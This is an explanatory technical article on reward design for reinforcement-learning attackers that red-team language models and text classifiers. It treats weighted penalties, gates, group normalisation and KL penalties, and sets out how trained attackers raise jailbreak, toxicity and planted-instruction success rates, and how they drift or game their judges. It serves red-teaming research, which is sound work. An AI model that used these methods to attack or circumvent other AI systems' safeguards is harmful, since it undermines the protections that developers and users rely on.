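# Rewards, penalties and hard constraints in reinforcement-learning attacks on target models

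## Learned attackers, target models and the two demands on an attack

Red teaming means attacking a system, usually one's own, to find and repair its faults. An attack on a language model is a piece of text, such as a question, a request or a document for the model to read. For years people wrote these tests by hand, which is slow and expensive and finds only the faults that somebody thought to look for. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a second language model to write the tests. In one version of their method, they trained this model by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored highly. The model that learns to write the tests is the attacker, and the model under test is the target model. The target may be a classifier that labels texts, a chat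 model, or an application with filters around a chat model.

A model that has learned to deflect a fixed list of known attacks is still vulnerable to an opponent who changes approach, as *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out. A trained attacker can find new approaches, and the developer can use its successful attacks to retrain the model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this cycle for an agent that operates a web browser. The company trained an attacker against the agent, trained a new version of the agent on the attacks that had worked, and released that version to all users. SiliconANGLE (July 2026) reported on GPT-Red, an internal OpenAI system in which attacker and defenders train against each other. The defenders earn reward both for resisting attacks and for finishing their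 ordinary tasks.

Reinforcement learning suits this work because the attacker needs only a score for the target's output, not access to the target's inner workings. The judge, which supplies the score, can be a classifier, another language model or a fixed rule.

The developer wants the score to reflect both harmfulness and fidelity. Harmfulness is how far the attack makes the target fail in the way under test, such as a wrong label from a classifier or an unsafe reply from a chat model. Fidelity is how far the attack keeps the meaning, label or goal it started from. The two conflict because changing the question is often the easiest way to change a model's answer.

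### One round of training

Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, describe a loop they built at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia to test the safeguards around a financial-services model. In each round, the attacker writes twelve attacks for each of four goals, and all 48 go to the target. The judge reads each response and gives it a compliance score *c* between 0 and 1, which is low when the target has failed. The attacker's reward is *r* = 1 − *c*. An update then changes the attacker's weights before the next round. The reported runs lasted fifty rounds.

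The policy is the attacker, treated as a rule that gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text so far. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attackers of this sort, describes choosing a token as an action. In the bank's loop, the reward comes only after the attacker has finished the whole text and the target has answered, so the same number has to be used for every token in the text.

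A reward of 0.4 means little by itself. It is a good result against a stubborn target and a poor one against a weak target. The advantage is the reward measured against some expectation, and group normalisation, the method of the algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), takes that expectation from the other attempts at the same task:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of attempt *i*, *μ* is the mean reward of its group, and *σ* is the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) use an older method, which subtracts a baseline but does not divide by a measure of spread.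 Their baseline is the average reward that their attacker's earlier candidates for the same sentence had earned.

Liu and colleagues add 0.1 to *σ* so that trivial differences in reward don't count as large ones. With this addition, two attempts with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 have advantages of about −0.05 and +0.05 instead of −1 and +1. If eleven of the twelve attacks on a goal earn 0 and one earns 1, the success has an advantage of about 2.4 and each failure about −0.2, so a single attempt largely decides what the attacker learns from that goal.

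If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the attacker learns nothing from that group. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero in that case, and the bank's loop drops the group. This is one reason to use a graded reward, which lets the attacker learn from a group of twelve refusals if one is weaker than the rest and scores above 0.

The same arithmetic can also cancel a penalty for infidelity. A constant added to every reward in a group has no effect on the update, because it raises the mean by the same amount. The penalty therefore matters only to the extent that it differs between attempts at the same task. If all twelve rewrites of a sentence have lost its meaning to the same degree, the penalty disappears and the update still favours the most harmful rewrite. The formula also uses only rewards, so if the lone success in the example above got its reward by changing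 the subject, the update moves the attacker towards changing the subject, with the full weight of 2.4.

### Two kinds of attacker

Some attackers are given a text or a goal to be faithful to. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an attacker that replaces a few tokens of a given document. The attacker in *CHASE* (2026) rewrites a base request, and an independent judge scores from 0 to 1 how well the rewrite keeps the request's intent. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) instead generate many goals and give each its own test. One of their harmless examples is to make the target recommend daily exercise, and the judge then checks whether the reply does so. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) follows a similar plan, with a language model writing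 a scoring rubric for each goal. Fidelity to a text can be judged by comparing the rewrite with the original. This doesn't work for a goal, because the attacker may use any wording, so the judge has to check whether the target did the particular thing the goal describes.

Other attackers invent their own prompts. Perez and colleagues wanted theirs to write questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot, and required only that the questions also be well formed and varied. The language model they started with got offensive replies to 3.7% of its questions. After reinforcement learning, at the setting that least restricted its drift from the original model, it got them to over 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. The questions lost variety but not meaning, since they had no original meaning to preserve.

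Studies of the two kinds often use the same algorithms, and results about how the algorithms behave mostly carry over from one kind to the other. Whether a penalty cancels within a group, or whether a policy narrows when nothing constrains it, depends on the values that enter the update, not on what those values measure. The size of an effect may not carry over, because an attacker that must start from a different film review each time is probably less able to settle on a single sentence than one that can write anything.

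Findings about fidelity do not transfer between attackers that invent prompts and attackers that rewrite them. A rule that keeps an inventing attacker's prompts readable has not been shown to preserve the meaning of a rewriting attacker's prompts. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) tested nearly this distinction in a translation game. Rewarding text to which a language model assigned high probability somewhat reduced the decay of the language, but the messages still lost their intended meaning. Only a further constraint tied to meaning preserved both the language and the meaning. Conversely, a rate of preserved meaning measured for a rewriting attacker has no counterpart for an inventing attacker, which has no original prompt to preserve.

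### Three kinds of drift

Drift is the loss of fidelity over the course of training or a conversation. It takes three forms, and a rule that prevents one may not prevent the others.

An attacker can drift from the language of its starting model, so that its text becomes repetitive, ungrammatical or strange. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, measured this in a game where one model describes a picture so that another can pick it out. They scored each message by its log probability under an ordinary language model. The score was about −9 for a captioning model and −442 after unrestrained training on the game's reward, which produced messages that repeated one word over and over. The KL penalty lowers the attacker's reward as its output probabilities move away from those of its starting model. It acts directly on this kind of drift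 and only indirectly on other kinds.

A reworded text can drift from the original meaning and still be good English. Take an attack that rewords film reviews so that a classifier mistakes positive ones for negative, or the reverse. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a real case from TextFooler, an automatic word-substitution attack that doesn't use reinforcement learning. The original review called a film "riveting" and a "surprisingly romantic ride", and the classifier correctly labelled it positive. The reworded version called the film "baffling" and a "surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the label changed to negative. This counted as a success for the attack, but a reader would also call the second review negative, in so far as it means anything, so the classifier made no mistake. Learned attackers also change the meaning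 in this way. During training, the paraphraser of Roth and colleagues turned a complaint that a film failed to hit its mark into a statement that it had hit it.

An attacker can also drift from its assigned goal while the text it writes looks proper, in which case the drift shows in the target's reply. Liu and colleagues give an invented example in which the goal is to obtain a recipe for chocolate cake, but the reply contains a person's email address and telephone number and no recipe. A judge that looks for any violation records a break. Disclosing the contact details may well be a fault worth fixing, but it is not evidence about the goal under test. If the reward stands, the attacker learns to extract telephone numbers when its goal is to obtain a recipe.

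Lazaridou and colleagues divide drift into structural, semantic and pragmatic kinds, which match the categories used here only loosely. Structural and semantic drift correspond fairly well to loss of language and loss of meaning. Pragmatic drift is a gap between the effect of the rewarded model's message on its trained partner and its effect on a human. In one test, the speaker could choose only among human-written captions of the right picture, so its messages were fluent and true. When training also adjusted how both models processed the images, the partner picked the right picture 96% of the time and human listeners 88%. The models had learned to interpret ordinary sentences in a way that people did not share. A fixed judge cannot develop a shared interpretation with the attacker in this way, but the attacker can still learn what the judge rewards instead of what the developer meant.

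### What a success rate counts

The usual measure of an attacker is its attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that in practice this is the share of goals the attacker achieves, not the share of attacks that succeed, as the name suggests, and that studies differ in how many tries each goal gets. Extra tries can raise the rate a lot. An attack with a 1% chance of working has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

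For the film reviews, the rate counts every change in the classifier's label as a success for the attack, even when the edit changed the review's true label and the classifier read it correctly. The developer should repair only the misreadings. Training on the correct readings as if they were failures would teach the target to call an unfavourable review favourable.

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) show how much this matters in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. They asked 43 people to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing individual words in film reviews while preserving the sentiment, and ran four automatic attacks on the same reviews. Other people then judged the sentiment of the altered reviews. The last column below gives the product of the two measured rates.

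| Attack | Changed the classifier's label | Of these, kept the sentiment | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |

By success rate the human participants beat two of the algorithms. Once the sentiment has to survive, they come last.

TextFooler does very well here, which seems inconsistent with the "motorbike" review. But Morris and colleagues had asked the stricter question of whether the rewording kept the meaning. On partly different texts, their readers gave TextFooler an average of 3.28 out of 5, where 4 meant they agreed that it had. When the researchers tightened the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar check, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. A text can keep its verdict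 without keeping its meaning or grammar, so any figure for fidelity depends on what the attack was supposed to preserve.

Joint success is the share of single attempts that are both harmful enough and faithful enough. With *h* for an attempt's harmfulness score, *f* for its fidelity score and a threshold for each, it is the number of attempts that pass both thresholds, divided by the number of attempts. The restriction to single attempts matters. Over a batch of 48 candidates, one may fool the target and another may keep the meaning without any candidate doing both. (The table's last column is looser, since the participants and the algorithms could try many substitutions on each review.)

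Joint success cannot be calculated from separate averages. If 60% of attempts are harmful enough and 60% are faithful enough, anywhere from 20% to 60% may be both, depending on how far the two groups overlap. Chen and colleagues report that their attacker cut the accuracy of language-inference classifiers to about 2%, and they report the average similarity of original and altered texts separately. Because nearly every attack succeeded, joint success is roughly the share of texts that stayed faithful enough. The average similarity does not give that share, since a mean of 0.8 could come from a batch in which every text scores 0.8 or one in which four-fifths score 1 and the rest 0. Zheng and colleagues do measure joint success for attackers that invent their prompts, counting only prompts that draw toxic enough replies and that a detector does not class as gibberish. Their second condition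 concerns readability rather than faithfulness.

To train an attacker to achieve joint success, developers have to include fidelity in its reward, not just measure joint success after training. They can include it in four ways. A fixed-weight penalty subtracts from the reward for infidelity, as in *h* − *λ*(1 − *f*), where the developer sets the weight *λ* before training. A hard gate gives an attempt no reward unless its fidelity passes a threshold. A graded gate multiplies the two scores, *h* × *f*, so the reward shrinks as fidelity falls. An adaptive constraint limits average infidelity through a penalty weight that rises while the attacker exceeds the limit and falls while it stays within the limit.

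## Rewards and penalties with fixed weights

The simplest way to combine several demands is to add them up. Harmfulness gets a weight of 1, and every other demand becomes a score with a weight that the developer sets before training:

*r* = *h* + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …

In the reward *h* − *λ*(1 − *f*), the fixed weight *λ* sets how much extra harmfulness (*h*) makes up for a loss of fidelity (*f*). Suppose an attacker rewords the same film review twice. The first version drifts from the original, with a harmfulness of 0.9 and a fidelity of 0.4. The second stays closer, with a harmfulness of 0.5 and a fidelity of 0.9. The first earns 0.9 − 0.6*λ* and the second 0.5 − 0.1*λ*, so they tie at *λ* = 0.8. The attacker learns to drift if the weight is smaller than this and to stay faithful if it is larger.

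Because harmfulness can't exceed 1, a large weight rules out large losses of fidelity. At *λ* = 5, no gain in harmfulness makes up for a loss of more than 0.2. But at any finite weight, a gain in harmfulness can still outweigh a small enough loss, and some behaviours that balance harmfulness and fidelity never score highest at any weight.

### How the sum grew

Perez and colleagues used a short version of the sum in 2022. Their harm score was −log(1 − *q*), where *q* is the judge's probability that the target's reply is offensive. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.7 at *q* = 0.5, 3.0 at 0.95 and 4.6 at 0.99. The score has no upper limit, so the attacker gains a lot by getting an almost certainly offensive reply instead of a probably offensive one.

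They subtracted a KL penalty to stop the attacker from settling on a single high-scoring question. The penalty had a weight of *α* and the rest of the objective had a weight of 1 − *α*. Lowering *α* from 0.4 to 0.3 raised the share of offensive replies from 13.9% to 42.3%, but the questions became far more alike. Any text without a question mark received a flat −3, while a proper question that drew an innocuous reply received about 0. Leaving out the question mark therefore lowered the reward by about as much as moving the judge from *q* = 0 to *q* = 0.95 would raise it.

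Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, traced the repetition to two causes. Reinforcement learning tends towards a policy that always does the same thing. Also, neither the harm score nor the KL penalty gives any credit for a new prompt, so even a policy that still chooses at random can go on choosing among a few old favourites. They added terms for both:

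*r* = *R* + *G* − *β*·KL + *λ*₀*H* + *λ*₁*B*₁ + *λ*₂*B*₂

*R* is the toxicity of the target's reply, from 0 to 1. *H* is an entropy bonus that rewards the attacker for spreading its probability over many texts, which addresses the first cause. *B*₁ and *B*₂ address the second cause by falling as a prompt becomes more similar to the attacker's earlier prompts, either in its word sequences (*B*₁) or in its meaning, as represented by a sentence-embedding model (*B*₂). *G* is the negative of a detector's estimated probability that the prompt is gibberish. Hong and colleagues used *G* only when the target was an instruction-following model, because they wanted prompts that a person might plausibly type.

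The entropy bonus alone slightly raised the variety of meanings and the share of toxic replies, but did not change the variety of wording. The word-sequence term increased both kinds of variety. Using all the terms together gave the most variety, with about as many toxic replies as the other combinations. The gibberish term was easy to satisfy, and every method compared ended up producing mostly readable text.

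None of these terms measures fidelity, since the attacker invents its prompts. For an attacker that rewrites a given text, the novelty terms could discourage faithful rewrites, because these resemble one another.

Beutel and colleagues changed the harm score. An attacker can repeatedly satisfy a general measure of toxicity with nearly the same prompt, and some faults have no general measure. For example, if an assistant obeys an instruction planted in a web page, whether its reply is wrong depends on what the user asked for. So they used a separate test for each attack goal, and the reward was the probability that a language model answers "yes" when asked whether the reply meets it. For planted instructions, this test was the only measure of success, and the trained attackers achieved their goals in 32% to 42% of attempts, compared with 2% for the model they started from.

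For unsafe replies, Beutel and colleagues used a reward that weighted the goal test and a general moderation score at 0.5 each. Their attackers succeeded in 79% to 89% of attempts by the general score. On the goal test, an attacker trained on single attempts succeeded 15% of the time, and attackers trained to make a series of varied attempts succeeded 3% of the time. The attackers had mostly learned to raise the general score and ignore the goal. This can happen with an average because an attempt that scores 0.9 on moderation and 0 on the goal earns 0.45, while one that scores 0.4 on both earns 0.40.

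They multiplied their other terms, which scored resemblance to a sample attack, stylistic difference from earlier attempts, and length, because they found that this best kept the attacker from ignoring any one of them. They averaged the goal test instead, and the attacker came to ignore it. Averaging may not fully explain this, since an attacker that almost never achieves a goal also has little to learn from.

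### A weight on similarity: RL-ATTACK

In the RL-ATTACK system of Chen and colleagues, the weight applies to fidelity to a given text. The reward is a weighted average,

*r* = *α*·*r*ₐ + (1 − *α*)·*r*ₛ

where *r*ₛ is the similarity between the original and altered texts according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The harm term *r*ₐ depends on the target's confidence in the correct label before the attack (*C*) and after it (*C*′). Chen and colleagues tried three ways of turning lost confidence into reward. The last three columns give the reward in worked cases.

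| Version | Formula | 0.9 falls to 0.4 | 0.6 falls to 0.1 | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *C* − *C*′ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | sigmoid(*C* − *C*′) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| C | *C*(*C* − *C*′) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 |

Version A uses the drop unchanged. Version B passes it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, to reduce the influence of extreme values. Version C rewards a drop more when the target was confident to begin with.

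The choice of version also changes the effect of *α*. A drop in confidence lies between −1 and 1, so version B ranges only from 0.27 to 0.73. A small change in the drop changes B only a fifth to a quarter as much as it changes A. At the same *α*, similarity therefore counts four to five times as much relative to harmfulness under B as under A.

Chen and colleagues tested 99 configurations, combining all three versions with eleven values of *α* from 0 to 1 and limits of three, five or ten altered tokens. They used the chat-model task, where the training reward came from Llama Guard, a classifier of unsafe content, instead of the chat models. They compared the configurations by the share of attacks that failed, not by similarity. The share ranged from 64% to 80%, with a mean of 71% and a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and no version, limit or value of *α* had a consistent advantage.

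This is weak evidence that the weight doesn't matter, because the grid was probably too noisy to show its effect. Even setting *α* to 0, which removes the attacker's incentive to do harm, made no consistent difference. The test set had fifty prompts, so a rate of 71% has a standard error of about 6 points, more than the spread between configurations. Four trained attackers that each scored 68% on these prompts left between 2% and 22% of another set intact.

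The final attacker uses version A, a limit of three tokens and *α* = 1, which switches off the similarity term. The search that applies the trained attacker doesn't use similarity either. It keeps the substitutions that most reduce the target's confidence and stops once the attack succeeds. The results below therefore show how much similarity a limit on edits preserves by itself. "Intact" means the share of altered texts that a classifier still labels correctly, or the share of a chat model's replies that the judge considers safe. SNLI and MNLI are collections of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first.

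| Target, with judge for chat models | Intact, untrained attacker | Intact, trained | Similarity, untrained | Similarity, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI classifier | 5.7% | 2.0% | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| MNLI classifier, matched topics | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| MNLI classifier, mismatched topics | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 7B, Llama Guard | 87.0% | 82.0% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama Guard | 15.5% | 11.5% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
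| GPT-5.4-mini, Llama Guard | 97.7% | 92.6% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 2 7B, OpenAI Moderation | 85.3% | 81.0% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, OpenAI Moderation | 61.5% | 42.0% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenAI Moderation | 84.4% | 84.0% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Training strengthened the attack in all nine settings, though most of the gains against chat models were only slightly larger than their standard errors of 3 to 5 points. Similarity never fell, and on the classifiers it rose even though the attacker was not rewarded for it, probably because a better attacker needs fewer edits. The share of altered tokens fell from 6.0% to 5.1% on SNLI and by slightly more on MNLI. Against the chat models, an attack that rephrases whole prompts scored only 0.44 to 0.60 for similarity.

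A hard limit on edits thus served the purpose that Chen and colleagues had intended for the weighted term. The limit doesn't guarantee fidelity, since changing "indoors" to "outdoors" alters only one word and can reverse the correct answer.

### Limiting what harmfulness can earn

A developer can also cap the reward for harmfulness instead of raising the penalty for infidelity. If harmfulness counts only up to 0.5, the two film-review attempts earn the same harmfulness reward, and the faithful one scores higher overall at any positive *λ*.

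*Reverse Constitutional AI* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies a related limit earlier, while training the reward model. The system generates toxic text for safety tests and has no target model, so its results concern the coherence of the text, not the fidelity of an attack. The reward model learns from pairs of texts in which one ranks higher for toxicity and coherence. If it gives the higher-ranked text a reward of *r*₁ and the other *r*₂, it implies a probability *P* = sigmoid(*r*₁ − *r*₂) that the first is better. Training normally pushes *P* towards 1. Probability clamping raises any *P* below 0.4 to 0.4 and lowers any *P* above 0.6 to 0.6.

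Without clamping, the generator began to repeat a few highly rewarded themes, sometimes unrelated to the request. Clamping raised its coherence from 2.82 to 3.24 on a scale of 1 to 5 and increased a measure of diversity by 42.6%. Fang and colleagues also tried ranges of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.8, and the narrowest range worked best.

They say the gain comes from avoiding saturation. The reward model stops learning near *P* = 1, and clamping is supposed to keep it where it can still learn finer distinctions. But an ordinary clamp stops the learning sooner. *P* reaches 0.6 when the two rewards differ by only 0.41, and the training loss is flat beyond that point. The loss is also flat below 0.4, so the reward model learns nothing from pairs it ranks badly wrong. A more likely explanation for the gain is that the rewards end up closer together, so the generator has less to gain from extremes.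 The evidence for the gain comes from only one family of models, and the same language model ranked the training pairs and scored the coherence.

### The size of a penalty under group normalisation

A developer who wants to be strict might make the penalty very large. Under group normalisation this can backfire. Take four attempts at one task: an unfaithful one that earns −*p*, two faithful but harmless ones that earn 0, and a faithful and harmful one that earns 1. Their mean is (1 − *p*)/4 and their standard deviation is √(3*p*² + 2*p* + 3)/4. Dividing the difference in reward between the success and a harmless attempt, which is always 1, by this standard deviation gives the gap between their advantages:

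gap = 4 / √(3*p*² + 2*p* + 3)

| Penalty *p* | Advantage, unfaithful | Advantage, harmless | Advantage, success | Gap, success over harmless | Gap, harmless over unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.73 | 2.31 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 3 | −1.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 10 | −1.72 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 2.23 |

With no penalty, the update favours the success and treats the unfaithful attempt like any other failure. At *p* = 10, it raises the probability of all three faithful attempts, the harmless ones nearly as much as the success. The attacker learns to produce valid text but almost nothing about what makes the target fail. Raising *p* from 3 to 10 hardly changes the unfaithful attempt's own advantage, so it improves fidelity very little, and it removes two-thirds of the remaining harm signal.

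Once the attacker stops making unfaithful attempts, the penalty disappears from the group, so the harm signal recovers. By then, however, the attacker may have learned to return the original text almost unchanged. If it does that in all four attempts, they all earn 0 and it learns nothing from the group.

When a group contains only two levels of reward, a small penalty has the same effect as a large one. Suppose all four attempts fail and one is penalized, so the rewards are −*p*, 0, 0 and 0. The advantages are then −1.73 for the penalized attempt and 0.58 for each of the others, whether *p* is 0.01 or 1,000. *GDPO* (2026) gives a similar example with two attempts, where rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 2. Groups with only two reward levels are common early in training, when few attacks work.

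*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves more generally that when one term accounts for most of the spread within a group, normalisation cancels that term's coefficient. In the training runs it analyses, each group pooled up to 200 separate steps, and a tiny bonus for correct predictions led to advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9. A single outlier among *n* scores can have an advantage of at most about √(*n* − 1), which is 14 for a pool of 200 and 1.73 for a group of four, so a rare penalty can have a stronger effect in a larger group.

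Adding a constant to the standard deviation, as Liu and colleagues do with their 0.1, makes the size of small penalties matter again to some extent. With only two levels of reward, a penalty of 0.01 then produces a gap in advantage of 0.10 instead of 2.31. The constant has almost no effect when penalties are large, since 0.1 is negligible beside a standard deviation of 4.5. Leaving out the division keeps the gap between the success and a harmless attempt at 1 for every *p*, but at *p* = 10 the unfaithful attempt then has an advantage of −7.75 and dominates the update in absolute terms.

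Another remedy is to normalise each term before adding them. Otherwise, as *Decomposer* (2026) points out, a term that varies a lot can dominate the advantage even when other terms have substantial weight. For the four attempts, the harm scores (0, 0, 0, 1) and the penalties (−*p*, 0, 0, 0) are normalised separately, each with their own mean and standard deviation. With equal weights, the sums are −2.31, 0, 0 and 2.31 for any positive *p*. The full method, which *GDPO* introduced, then rescales the sums across the whole batch. The developer controls the balance through the weights instead of the size of the penalty.

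Separate normalisation also distinguishes attempts that a plain sum treats as equal. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that when the terms are added before normalisation, attempts with equal totals get equal advantages, whatever the mix of terms. At *λ* = 0.8 both film-review attempts earn 0.42, so the update doesn't favour either. If the two attempts form a group and each term is normalised separately, with weights of 1 for harmfulness and 0.8 for fidelity, the drifting attempt has an advantage of 0.2 and the faithful one −0.2. The update then favours drift because harmfulness has the larger weight. Separate normalisation also magnifies trivial differences. If a group's fidelity scores are 0.99, 1, 1 and 1, the first attempt gets a large penalty for fidelity.

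The balance can also shift during training, because the attacker learns to satisfy some terms before others. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) describes this in image classification, where an easy reward for correct formatting reached its maximum early and diluted the reward for accuracy. A term that every attempt in a group satisfies cancels out within that group, so the dilution must come from groups where some attempts still fail it. Similarly, a gibberish penalty in an attacker's reward could cause a rare lapse in readability to outweigh the differences in harmfulness.

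### Why a weight suits one target and fails on another

The right weight depends on how much the attacker gains by drifting, which varies between targets. In the film-review example, the two attempts tied at *λ* = 0.8, which is the difference in harmfulness (0.4) divided by the difference in fidelity (0.5). Against a tougher classifier, the faithful rewording might score only 0.2 for harmfulness, while the drifting one still scores 0.9 because any competent classifier will change its label when the review expresses the opposite opinion. The tie then moves to 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, so a weight of 1 is enough to keep the attacker faithful against the first classifier but not the second.

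Group normalisation complicates this, because a term's influence depends on its spread as well as its weight. If harmfulness has a standard deviation of 0.3 within a group and fidelity 0.1, equal weights give harmfulness three times the influence. Against a target that refuses nearly everything, the standard deviation of harmfulness might be only 0.02, and fidelity then has five times the influence. A tougher target can therefore require a larger fidelity weight to discourage drift, but also a smaller one to keep fidelity from outweighing harmfulness. Which need is greater depends on how often the attacker succeeds, and that changes during training.

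Hong and colleagues set the weights of both novelty terms to 1, which worked best in their tests, probably because those terms and the harm score cover similar ranges. They used the same weights in all their experiments, but warned that the best values may depend on the model or the task. Beutel and colleagues applied those weights with a larger attacker against GPT-4 Turbo, and the success rate over three runs averaged 69%, with a spread of 42 points either way. An attacker rewarded only for the moderation score and for brevity averaged 96%, with a spread of 5 points. The attacker, target and judge all differed from those in Hong's tests, so the weights may not be the only cause of the weaker result. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, also found that attacks using the default weights were much less successful against tougher chat models.

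## The penalty for moving away from the starting model

The KL penalty depends on how far the attacker has moved from its starting model, whereas similarity scores and gibberish detectors are based on the text itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the penalty as still the most popular way, as of 2026, to restrain a language model that learns from a reward.

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

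*D*(*π*‖*π*₀) = Σₓ *π*(*x*) log(*π*(*x*) / *π*₀(*x*))

Here *π*(*x*) is the probability that the attacker writes text *x*, and *π*₀(*x*) is the probability that the starting model writes it. The logarithm is 0 if the text's probability has not changed, 2.3 if the text has become ten times as likely, and negative if it has become less likely. The divergence is the average of this logarithm over the texts the attacker writes. It is 0 when the two models give every text the same probability and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the attacker rewrites a given text, both probabilities depend on that original, and the sum runs over possible rewrites.

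### The best policy under the penalty

With a penalty weight of *β*, the attacker maximises

*J*(*π*) = Σₓ *π*(*x*)*r*(*x*) − *β D*(*π*‖*π*₀)

Without the second term, the best policy writes only the highest-scoring text, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out. This would happen even with a perfect judge. With the penalty, the best policy is the starting model with each probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward:

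*π*\*(*x*) = *π*₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of *π*₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*) over all texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives *r*(*x*) = *β* log(*π*\*(*x*)/*π*₀(*x*)) + *β* log *Z*. Putting this into the objective leaves

*J*(*π*) = *β* log *Z* − *β D*(*π*‖*π*\*)

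The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is 0 only when *π* equals *π*\*, so *π*\* is the best policy. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence, which is stronger when *β* is smaller.

Dividing the formula for one text by the formula for another cancels *Z*, so the odds between the two texts are their odds under the starting model multiplied by exp((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/*β*). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this ratio to explain how a flawed judge does damage. If the judge scores the worse of two outputs higher, training moves the odds towards the worse one.

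Suppose the starting model rewords film reviews and loses the meaning 1% of the time. The judge scores rewrites only by the classifier's label, and gives 1.0 to those that lose the meaning and 0.5 to those that keep it. The odds of losing the meaning start at 1 to 99, and training multiplies them by exp(0.5/*β*).

| *β* | Factor on the odds | Drifted share of output | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
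| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 11% | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% | 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.6 |

Halving *β* squares the factor, so a modest change in this weight can increase drifted text from a small share of the output to most of it. At *β* = 0.1, drifting raises the attacker's average reward from 0.505 to 0.80. Subtracting the penalty of 0.1 × 2.1 = 0.21 leaves 0.59, which is still higher than the 0.505 without drifting.

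### What the penalty protects

The penalty favors text that the starting model is likely to produce, which can include a fluent rewrite with the wrong meaning. A faithful rewrite may receive a larger penalty if it contains an unusual name or a rare word.

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how loosely a prompt's likelihood is related to its quality. Three grammatical prompts had almost equal harm scores, but their log probabilities under the starting model were about −83, −88 and −26. The third prompt was shorter, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it.

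The penalty protects meaning to the extent that the starting model already preserves it. If the starting model in the example drifted 0.01% of the time instead of 1%, drift would reach only 1.5% at *β* = 0.1. A developer can therefore gain more from a starting model that paraphrases carefully than from a somewhat larger *β*.

A second reason for the penalty applies less well to attackers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that when people train a judge on samples from the starting model, keeping the policy near that model keeps the judge accurate but limits what the policy can learn. An attacker's judge is often a general safety classifier that never saw the starting model's output, in which case staying close to that model gives no particular assurance that the judge is right.

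### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

The formula for *π*\* describes a spread of texts, but ordinary reinforcement learning may not reach it. Lee and colleagues used a standard algorithm with a KL penalty to train an attacker against the chat model Gemma-2b-it. The attacker drew toxic replies 98% of the time, but its prompts were almost identical.

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are trained to produce each text with a probability proportional to its reward. For a positive reward *R*(*x*), the attacker minimises

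*L*(*x*) = (log *Z* + log *π*(*x*) − log *R*(*x*))²

where *Z* is now a number that the attacker learns along with its policy. The loss is zero for every text only if *π*(*x*) = *R*(*x*)/*Z*. Because this must hold for any text, whichever model wrote it, the attacker can also learn from stored attempts.

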